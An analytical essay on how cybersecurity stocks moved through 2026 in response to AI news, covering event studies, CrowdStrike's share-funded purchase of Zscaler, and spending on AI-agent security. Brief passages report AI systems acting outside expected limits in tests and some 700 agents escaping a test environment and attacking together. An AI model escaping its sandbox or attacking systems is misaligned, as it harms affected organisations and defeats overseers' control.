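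In the three days around February 24, the service firms lost 6.4% relative to the benchmark and the financial firms 2.6%. Over the two days starting on February 24, the service firms lost only 0.9%, so most of their fall came on February 23, the day of CrowdStrike's largest fall. Gong concludes that investors marked down the firms whose revenue the technology threatened more than the firms that would use it, which is the substitution effect in a neighbouring industry. The result is modest, because the same fears may have lowered the seven benchmark firms' shares that week, and in a regression comparing all 31 firms, the service firms' extra loss falls just short of statistical significance.

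Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) cover far more companies in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They measured AI use from 380 trillion tokens that customers bought through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than four hundred models, and estimated how closely each company's share price followed growth in that use. In the five days around releases by the leading AI companies, the shares that followed AI use most closely beat those that followed it least by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant.

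Borri and colleagues sort companies by how their shares behave rather than by what they sell, so security firms could be in either group. Their data end in April 2026, before most of the recovery. A test for this industry would measure the link between each security firm's shares and AI use before and after April, to see whether the link had changed sign.

They also found that the most exposed shares earned 0.60% a week more than the least exposed, and 0.34% a week more outside the weeks of major releases. More than half of the difference therefore came in weeks without a major release. If security shares behave similarly, a study of announcement days would miss much of AI's effect on them.

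The market's reaction to a new Chinese AI model may help explain which security firms recovered. When Kimi K3 came out, futures tied to the expected share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI fell 1.8% and 5.0%, much less than the shares of Chinese companies that do little besides build models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* attributes such differences to a company's place in the production chain and whether it has complementary assets, such as customers and computing infrastructure, that keep their value when models get cheaper. Brooks made much the same argument about the security platforms, whose software already runs on customers' machines.

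The February falls don't fit this explanation well. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne both sell endpoint protection, but CrowdStrike lost almost three times as much in three trading days. Returns for the year through September 23 fit better. Fortinet was up 125.1% and Palo Alto 113.5%, while Rapid7, whose recurring revenue was shrinking, was down 13.9%, according to Castellano's *7 Cybersecurity Stocks Riding the AI Security Boom* (2026).

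### The rally and the first results

Palo Alto's shares rose 57% in May, from $179.32 to $281.69, while the Nasdaq 100 fund rose 9.5%. CrowdStrike's rose 33% in the first half of the month. *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*, a CNBC article, says that both stocks gained more than 70% between April and the end of May. Okta's shares rose later, closing at $91.10 on May 22, according to Stock Alarm, and 49% higher at $135.32 on June 3, according to Stoculator's *Okta, Inc. (OKTA) NASDAQ* (2026).

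The CNBC article credits Mythos for the recovery, though the model had supposedly caused the same shares to fall in April. No new model or product explains why investors began to see Mythos as good news, but they may have been learning about demand. In early June, Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, told analysts that more than 1,200 companies had contacted the firm about AI and that it had held 800 meetings in six weeks. Those six weeks began in late April, soon after the shares started to recover. The meetings may not lead to sales, and Arora warned against expecting a windfall in the next quarter.

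The first results after the rally were good, but the shares fell. CrowdStrike's fell 8% even though it raised its forecast for new recurring revenue, and Palo Alto's fell 3%. Some days later, CrowdStrike was still about 10% below its price before the results, according to MarketBeat's *Buy CrowdStrike Before the Stock Split?* (2026). The shares fell because investors expected even more after a 70% rise, not because of substitution or weak demand. Joseph Gallo, an analyst at Jefferies, pointed out that large companies take nine to twelve months to buy security software, so most AI-related sales wouldn't appear until 2027.

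By August, results had caught up with expectations. On August 27, the day after both firms reported, CrowdStrike rose 20%, its best day ever, and Okta rose 29%, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Threats Drive Surge in Cybersecurity Stocks* (2026). Both beat forecasts, raised their own forecasts and credited AI-driven threats. CrowdStrike's net new ARR of $333 million was more than $45 million above the top of its forecast, according to Equibles' *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc* (2026). According to Equibles, Okta's revenue grew only 10.6%, which is modest for a 29% jump in its share price, but in March investors had feared that its growth was fading.

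The rise in CrowdStrike's shares on August 27 is the year's clearest evidence of the demand effect in share prices. Equibles puts the shares' yearly volatility at 57%, which implies a typical daily move of about 3.6%. The rise was more than five times that, while none of the falls in the event study above reached three times a normal day's move. Some of CrowdStrike's growth may still have come from customers won from rivals or from its recovery after the 2024 outage.

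### Why similar news lifted the shares in September

In September, reports and executives described AI systems that had acted outside their expected limits in tests. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for more caution. A fund that tracks security firms gained 10.7% between September 11 and 18, with Palo Alto up 10.0% and Fortinet 8.8%. Castellano notes that no vendor had yet reported a surge in revenue from protecting AI agents.

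In both April and September, AI companies warned that their models could do serious damage to computer systems. The April warning came with a tool that finds and fixes flaws, which is work that security firms sell, but the September warning came without a product. Companies that use AI agents would need someone to limit what the agents can do, and investors expected security firms to get that work.

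Slower AI development would also delay the day when AI replaces security products. Calls for a slowdown could therefore explain why chip shares fell and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto rose on September 14, according to Insider Monkey's *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Rallied While AI Stocks Sank*. Chip makers lose sales if AI companies build less, while security firms can still sell protection against existing threats. However, investors were also reacting that day to a breach at the financial firm Revolut, which would have helped security shares anyway.

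Privette argues instead that investors misread the news in spring because they overlooked how much harder it is to fix flaws than to find them. The Glasswing backlog supports this. Privette also says that prices have since stopped reacting to AI companies' headlines, but a 10.7% gain in a week after warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that only the direction of the reaction changed.

Sales figures probably helped to change investors' minds, but they came too late to start the recovery, since most of the May rally happened before CrowdStrike and Palo Alto reported in June. The figures are also weaker evidence against substitution than they look, because customers who have decided to leave keep paying until their contracts end.

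The general market also affected security shares. The Nasdaq 100 fund lost 3.0% in February and 5.1% in March, then gained in April and May. Investors who are already selling software companies are more likely to see ambiguous news as a threat. Mythos Preview was ambiguous enough that security shares rose on the day of its launch and fell two days later, with no new facts about the model to explain the change. Journalists usually attribute such moves to the biggest recent headline, so "AI news" is partly an explanation that people attached to the 2026 price changes after seeing them.

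### The autumn fall

Security shares fell again in October and November for reasons that had little to do with security. Moadel (2026), in *Cybersecurity Stocks Slide as AI Financing Jitters Spread*, reported on October 16 that SentinelOne was down 9%, Palo Alto 7% and Zscaler 6% because investors worried about how AI companies would pay for their expansion. On November 5, after elections in which candidates from both parties had campaigned against data centres, Okta was down 10% and CrowdStrike 9% in afternoon trading, while Fortinet fell much less. The software firms with the largest gains that year generally fell furthest (Moadel, 2026, *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%*), but Okta was still up 98% for the year.

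Neither the substitution effect nor the demand effect predicts this fall. Limits on data centres should slow AI development, and security shares had risen in September alongside the prospect of slower development, but in November they fell. The most likely reason is that by then many investors held security shares as part of a bet on AI, and sold them together with their chip shares. CrowdStrike lost 13.4% in the five trading days to November 6, while the S&P 500 lost 2.7%. If b is 1.2, the market's fall explains about 3 points of CrowdStrike's loss. The remaining 10 points are only about 1.3 times CrowdStrike's normal five-day variation, because its shares had become so volatile.

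CrowdStrike closed at $216.90 on November 6, barely above its August 7 close of $214.42, according to CrowdStrike (2026). The autumn fall had erased the late-August jump and the September rally. Good results could still lift shares. Palo Alto rose 6.4% on November 19, according to YCharts' *Palo Alto Networks, Inc. (PANW)*, the day after its scheduled results.

Even after the fall, CrowdStrike's shares were up 85% for the year, which added about $100 billion to its market value. Over the same period, the company raised its forecast of the year's net new ARR by $116 million, which increased the ARR it expects at the end of its financial year by less than 2%, to about $6.6 billion. Investors were paying about 34 times that figure in November, compared with about 18 times in January.

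Nearly all of the year's gain therefore came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected ARR. They might be right if AI-driven threats keep demand growing for many years. For example, a firm whose ARR grows by 27.5% a year instead of 20% has about 80% more ARR after ten years, roughly matching the increase in CrowdStrike's price per dollar of ARR. Even three strong quarters can't show whether growth will stay that much faster for a decade.

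## CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Zscaler and the shape of the industry

Share prices can change an industry as well as reflect changes in it, because a firm with expensive shares can use them to buy other firms. On November 23, 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to use its shares to buy Zscaler in a deal worth about $43.9 billion. CrowdStrike mainly protects devices, while Zscaler checks the connections that people and programs make to websites and company applications.

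Zscaler's shareholders would get 1.135 CrowdStrike shares for each of theirs. At the previous Friday's close, those 1.135 shares were worth $260.41, nearly 34% above Zscaler's price of $194.82, according to Morningstar's *CrowdStrike to Buy Zscaler in $43.9 Billion Stock Swap* (2026). Zscaler's shareholders would own 15.9% of the merged company. They and regulators still have to approve the deal, and the companies expect to complete it between August 2027 and January 2028.

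CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in stock, the highest price yet for a firm that sells only security. Google paid $32 billion for Wiz, and Palo Alto Networks paid roughly $25 billion for CyberArk. Rojas (2026), in *A $43.9 billion all-stock deal fuses two rival cyber firms*, claims the Zscaler deal is larger than those two combined, but they total about $57 billion.

### The results published with the deal

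CrowdStrike reported its results for the quarter to October 31 on the same morning. Revenue rose 28% to $1.58 billion, ARR rose 27% to $6.26 billion and net new ARR rose 58% to a record $419.2 million, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. The 2024 outage explains much less of the 58% rise in net new ARR than of the 73% rise a year earlier, because sales had already recovered by the quarter used for comparison.

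CrowdStrike's forecasts give a rough idea of what it expected before Mythos Preview. In December 2025, it said it was confident that net new ARR would grow 20% in the financial year ending in January 2027. It raised that to 34% in August and 45% in November. Net new ARR was about $1 billion the year before, so the extra 25 points come to about $250 million, or 4% of current ARR. Another estimate of the surprise is about $200 million, because ARR would now be that much lower, at $6.05 billion, if it had kept growing at its October 2025 rate of 23%.

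Both estimates could be too low, since growth usually slows as a firm gets bigger, or too high, because they count customers won from rivals. The acceleration also began before Mythos Preview. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reports that ARR growth had sped up for five quarters in a row, which puts the start in the autumn of 2025. CrowdStrike's finance chief was already crediting "the AI-driven demand environment" that December.

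### Why CrowdStrike paid in shares

CrowdStrike could hardly have paid cash for Zscaler. It had $5.37 billion, and borrowing the other $38.5 billion at an assumed 6% would cost $2.3 billion a year in interest. That is more than its free cash flow (the cash left after running the business and investing in it), which was a record $474 million for the quarter, or $1.9 billion annualized.

Investors valued CrowdStrike at about $235 billion, or 38 times its annual recurring revenue (ARR), while they valued Zscaler at only about 8.5 times ARR before the offer. The offer raises Zscaler's multiple to 11.3. The table uses both firms' figures for the quarter to October 31. Zscaler's come from secwatch.observer's *Zscaler agrees to be acquired by CrowdStrike* (2026).

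| | CrowdStrike | Zscaler | Zscaler's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARR | $6.26 billion | $3.88 billion | 38% |
| Quarterly revenue | $1.58 billion | $0.95 billion | 38% |
| Quarterly free cash flow | $474 million | $417 million | 47% |
| Net new ARR | $419 million | $111 million | 21% |
| Ownership of the merged company | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

CrowdStrike's shareholders would give up 15.9% of the combined company and gain a business that brings in 38% of its revenue. On last quarter's figures, their share of free cash flow would rise from $474 million to $749 million (84.1% of the combined $891 million). This is why CrowdStrike expects the deal to raise free cash flow per share immediately, although one quarter can mislead because customers' annual payments are spread unevenly over the year. Zscaler's shareholders would get a smaller stake than its revenue suggests because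 Zscaler is growing more slowly. It accounts for 21% of the two firms' new subscriptions, which is much closer to 15.9%.

The 2026 rally in CrowdStrike's shares made the deal much cheaper for the company. At January's split-adjusted price of about $117, $43.9 billion would have taken about 375 million new shares instead of 191 million, and Zscaler's shareholders would have owned 27% of the merged company. Most of the rally came from investors paying more for each dollar of ARR, so enthusiasm about AI, whether or not AI-driven attacks justify it, reduced the number of new shares CrowdStrike needed for the purchase.

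CrowdStrike's shares fell about 8% on the Friday evening when news of the talks came out. They were still down 8.14% before trading opened on Monday, after the record results, according to Rojas, so the results seem to have made little difference. The fall cut CrowdStrike's value by about $19 billion, more than the $11 billion premium. Zscaler's shares rose 18.7%, adding about $6 billion, so the two firms together had lost about $13 billion.

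Investors may have doubted that the firms were worth more together. They may also have reasoned that managers prefer to pay in shares when they think the shares are overpriced. But the fall was only a little more than twice CrowdStrike's typical daily move, and prices before the market opens are based on few trades. The exchange ratio is fixed, so Zscaler's shareholders are already exposed to CrowdStrike's price. Both companies' shares rose about 14% on December 3, according to *Defense Stocks Wrap Up December 3, 2026* (2026), but so did Palo Alto's, so that day's gain had little to do with the merger.

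### What AI agents have to do with it

Zscaler's chief executive, Jay Chaudhry, told analysts, "Why now? Because of AI" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On CrowdStrike's 'Watershed' Zscaler Acquisition Deal*). George Kurtz of CrowdStrike described an AI agent that takes sensitive data from a laptop and sends it to an AI model the company hasn't approved. CrowdStrike's software would notice the agent's activity on the laptop, and Zscaler's would see where the data was going. The companies promise that the merged firm will stop the agent on the device and cut its connection in a single step.

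Kerravala (2026), in *CrowdStrike's Zscaler deal is a $44B vote for platformization*, finds this convincing because a firm that sees only the device or only the network sees half of what an agent does. But the two firms were already partners, with 16 links between their products and more than 2,000 shared customers, and separate companies can share alerts. Kurtz argues that only a single company can merge the data, the development plans and the contracts. CrowdStrike also wants to train its own security models on Zscaler's records of more than 750 billion transactions a day, which would be harder to arrange between partners.

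CrowdStrike also has ordinary commercial reasons for the deal. It would get access to about 8,000 Zscaler customers that don't yet buy from it. According to Rojas, the companies expect $500 million a year in savings within two years of completion and $1 billion a year in extra revenue within 30 months. The $11 billion premium equals 22 years of those savings, so the deal depends on selling more. If the whole $1 billion came from the 8,000 customers, each would have to spend $125,000 a year, about a third of what the average Zscaler customer pays now. If only one in four bought, each would have to spend $500,000. The revenue target looks ambitious, although CrowdStrike also hopes to sell Zscaler's products to its own smaller customers.

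None of this arithmetic depends on AI. Kerravala notes that people had been predicting the merger for some time, and CrowdStrike's business chief, Daniel Bernard, traced it to the companies' years of selling together. The deal might eventually have happened without AI agents or the rally, but without AI agents the main argument for doing it now would have been missing, and without the rally it would have cost CrowdStrike much more.

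If the same company controls a customer's devices and connections, one faulty update like CrowdStrike's in July 2024 could take down both. Some customers may keep two suppliers for that reason.

### Platforms and single-product firms

Security buyers have long had to choose between the best product for each job and a platform, a set of products from one supplier that share data and a contract. The move towards platforms began before Mythos Preview. In February 2024, Palo Alto cut its forecast to pay for its platform strategy, and Kerravala recalls that its shares fell 28% in a day. By late 2025, it had agreed to buy CyberArk and, for $3.35 billion, Chronosphere. Constellation Research's *CrowdStrike reports strong Q3, 22% revenue growth* described Palo Alto as competing with CrowdStrike to consolidate customers' purchases. Consolidation would therefore have continued without the attacks of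 2026. It is harder to know how far it would have gone if companies had never adopted AI, since Palo Alto and CrowdStrike were both already selling AI products in 2025.

Prepaid contracts give platforms an advantage. CrowdStrike's Falcon Flex customers commit to a spending amount, then switch on products as they need them. CrowdStrike's Daniel Bernard said the company signed more than 1,000 Flex deals in the quarter (Alspach 2026, *CrowdStrike’s Daniel Bernard On Entering Network Security ‘In First Place’*). Suppose a customer has $200,000 left of a $1 million commitment. A CrowdStrike product that uses $150,000 of that credit costs the customer nothing extra that year, while a specialist's product at the same price is a new bill, so it has to be worth $150,000 more to the customer. Forrester expected AI companies to use the same kind of bundling to take business from code scanners.

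Until now, CrowdStrike and Zscaler were good evidence for the specialists' side. Each led its own field, and they connected their products instead of merging, which Kerravala in effect calls the strongest argument against platforms. Now CrowdStrike is buying Zscaler, and other specialists are selling too. According to a headline in Otto (2026), *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*, the email-security firm Proofpoint is buying Varonis, which protects data, for $6.3 billion. This may be good news for start-ups, because a small firm with one good product may find a buyer more easily than it finds thousands of customers. CrowdStrike agreed in November to buy two small AI-security firms, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, and Rojas reports that Palo Alto was in talks to buy an Israeli one for possibly more than $500 million.

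The industry would still be far from concentrated if the deal went through. CrowdStrike and Zscaler together have about $10.1 billion of annual recurring revenue, roughly 4% of the $240 billion that Gartner expected customers to spend on security in 2026.

Zscaler's results also suggest that AI hasn't lifted every security firm equally. Its revenue grew 20%, but its annual recurring revenue rose only 2.9% during the quarter, compared with 7.2% for CrowdStrike. Autumn may be a slow season for Zscaler, which starts its financial year in August. Still, if fear of AI attacks were sending customers to every firm that can stop intruders, Zscaler should have benefited more.

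### Products that guard AI agents

Security for customers' own AI agents is the one part of the market that wouldn't exist without AI. In *CrowdStrike, Okta Warn AI Is Turning Cybersecurity Into an Enterprise Imperative*, Willing (2026) reports that Okta's chief executive, Todd McKinnon, described a customer that found 50 Claude agents on its systems and had 1,500 a few weeks later. An agent with a login can do damage by mistake or because an attacker has tricked it, and a company can't limit agents it doesn't know about. AI developers' own accidents also help vendors argue that companies need this security. Willing writes that an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that about 700 OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and attacked together.

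Sales of AI security products are small so far. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian has $100 million of annual recurring revenue. Okta, which says AI has made identity more important, told investors in August that AI security was unlikely to matter to its results this financial year but could from 2028. Gartner's forecast implies that spending on protecting AI systems will rise by about $2 billion in 2027, which is roughly 7% of the amount by which the whole security market grew in 2026 (about $27 billion). Some of that money may come out of budgets for older products, since checking what an AI agent may open is close to what identity firms already sell.

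### AI developers as suppliers and competitors

AI companies now sell to the security industry and compete with it. Anthropic gave CrowdStrike and Palo Alto early access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's Claude Security competes with specialist scanners. CrowdStrike is also building its own security models.

Bernard argued that AI can't replace a security firm's relationships with customers and resellers: "You can't vibe code your way to a channel" (vibe coding means having an AI model write software from plain instructions). The argument is convincing for a start-up that uses AI to copy a product in a month, but less so for Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft, which already have business customers.

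There is still no well-documented case of a listed security firm losing much revenue to an AI tool. Rapid7 comes closest, because it helps companies find vulnerabilities and its recurring revenue was shrinking in 2026. But its growth had stalled before Anthropic's code scanner came out, and larger platforms may have taken its customers. Private code-scanning firms such as Snyk and Checkmarx could be losing revenue without disclosing it, and existing contracts would delay losses at any firm. The best measurement so far of AI replacing security work concerns outside bug hunters, who moved away from the code of firms with early access to Mythos Preview.

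### Budgets, incident response and insurance

Total security spending has hardly changed in response to AI-driven attacks. In 2025, before any of the 2026 attacks, Gartner forecast growth of 12.5% for 2026, and its later forecast was 12.7%. The difference is about $400 million in a market of more than $200 billion. A bigger rise could still come in 2027, since large companies buy slowly. So far, the market would probably have had double-digit growth even without the attacks.

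CrowdStrike expects Zscaler to add more than $185 billion to its "addressable market" in 2029, seven times what Gartner expected customers to spend on network security in 2026. The $185 billion covers what customers might buy, and CrowdStrike and Gartner define the market differently, so it is a weak guide to future sales.

Demand for incident response is better evidence of real harm, because most customers call investigators after they suspect a break-in. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, reported on December 2 that attacks by AI agents and critical software flaws were raising that demand. Researchers at Palo Alto, which sells the service, warned that security teams would need to restructure to cope. This fits the long waits that Kurtz described. Investigators would still have had plenty of work without AI, since large data thefts by established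 gangs were common before ARTEX. Scares like PHP2Shell also create work when companies need to check that nobody got in. Incident response can't account for much of the industry's growth. CrowdStrike's subscriptions brought in $1.50 billion of its $1.58 billion in revenue, so all its services made up only about 5%.

A sceptic can therefore argue that customers are buying because they are afraid and are deploying AI, with little evidence that their losses have risen. Willing's account of the August results supports this. McKinnon wanted customers to invest before a big breach, and Willing concludes that demand is coming less from incidents and more from AI deployment. Kurtz made a similar point when he announced the merger: "Today, safety is required to let AI in." News coverage adds to the fear. ABC News' *Crowdstrike to acquire Zscaler in $44B deal* (2026) reported the deal alongside recent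 hacks of banks, supermarket refrigerators and a cryptocurrency exchange, though the exchange theft, at least, needed little AI.

Buying protection out of fear, before a loss, is often sensible, but the source of demand affects how long it will last. Spending driven by losses should continue as long as attacks do, while spending driven by AI deployment would slow if the AI boom did and companies added fewer agents. Investors seemed to treat security firms as dependent on the boom in November, when they sold security shares along with other AI shares.

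Cyber-insurance prices could help distinguish fear of attacks from actual losses, because insurers lose customers if they overestimate the danger and lose money on claims if they underestimate it. Prices rose steeply during the ransomware wave of 2020–22, then fell for several years as more insurers competed and customers improved their defences. Security spending kept growing while insurance prices fell.

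An insurer sets its price at roughly

premium = (chance of a claim × average claim) / share of premiums it plans to pay out.

With invented figures, a 1% yearly chance of a $200,000 claim gives an expected cost of $2,000. An insurer that plans to pay out 60% of its premiums charges $3,333. Suppose AI then doubles the number of claims, but the new ones average only $50,000 because cheaper attacks mostly add small victims. The expected cost rises to $2,500 and the premium to $4,167, which is 25% higher than before.

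Most policies last a year, so the autumn attacks will mainly affect renewals in 2027. Competition between insurers could hide a rise of that size, as it did when prices were falling. Insurers can also increase security firms' sales without raising premiums, by refusing to cover companies that lack endpoint protection or multi-factor authentication.
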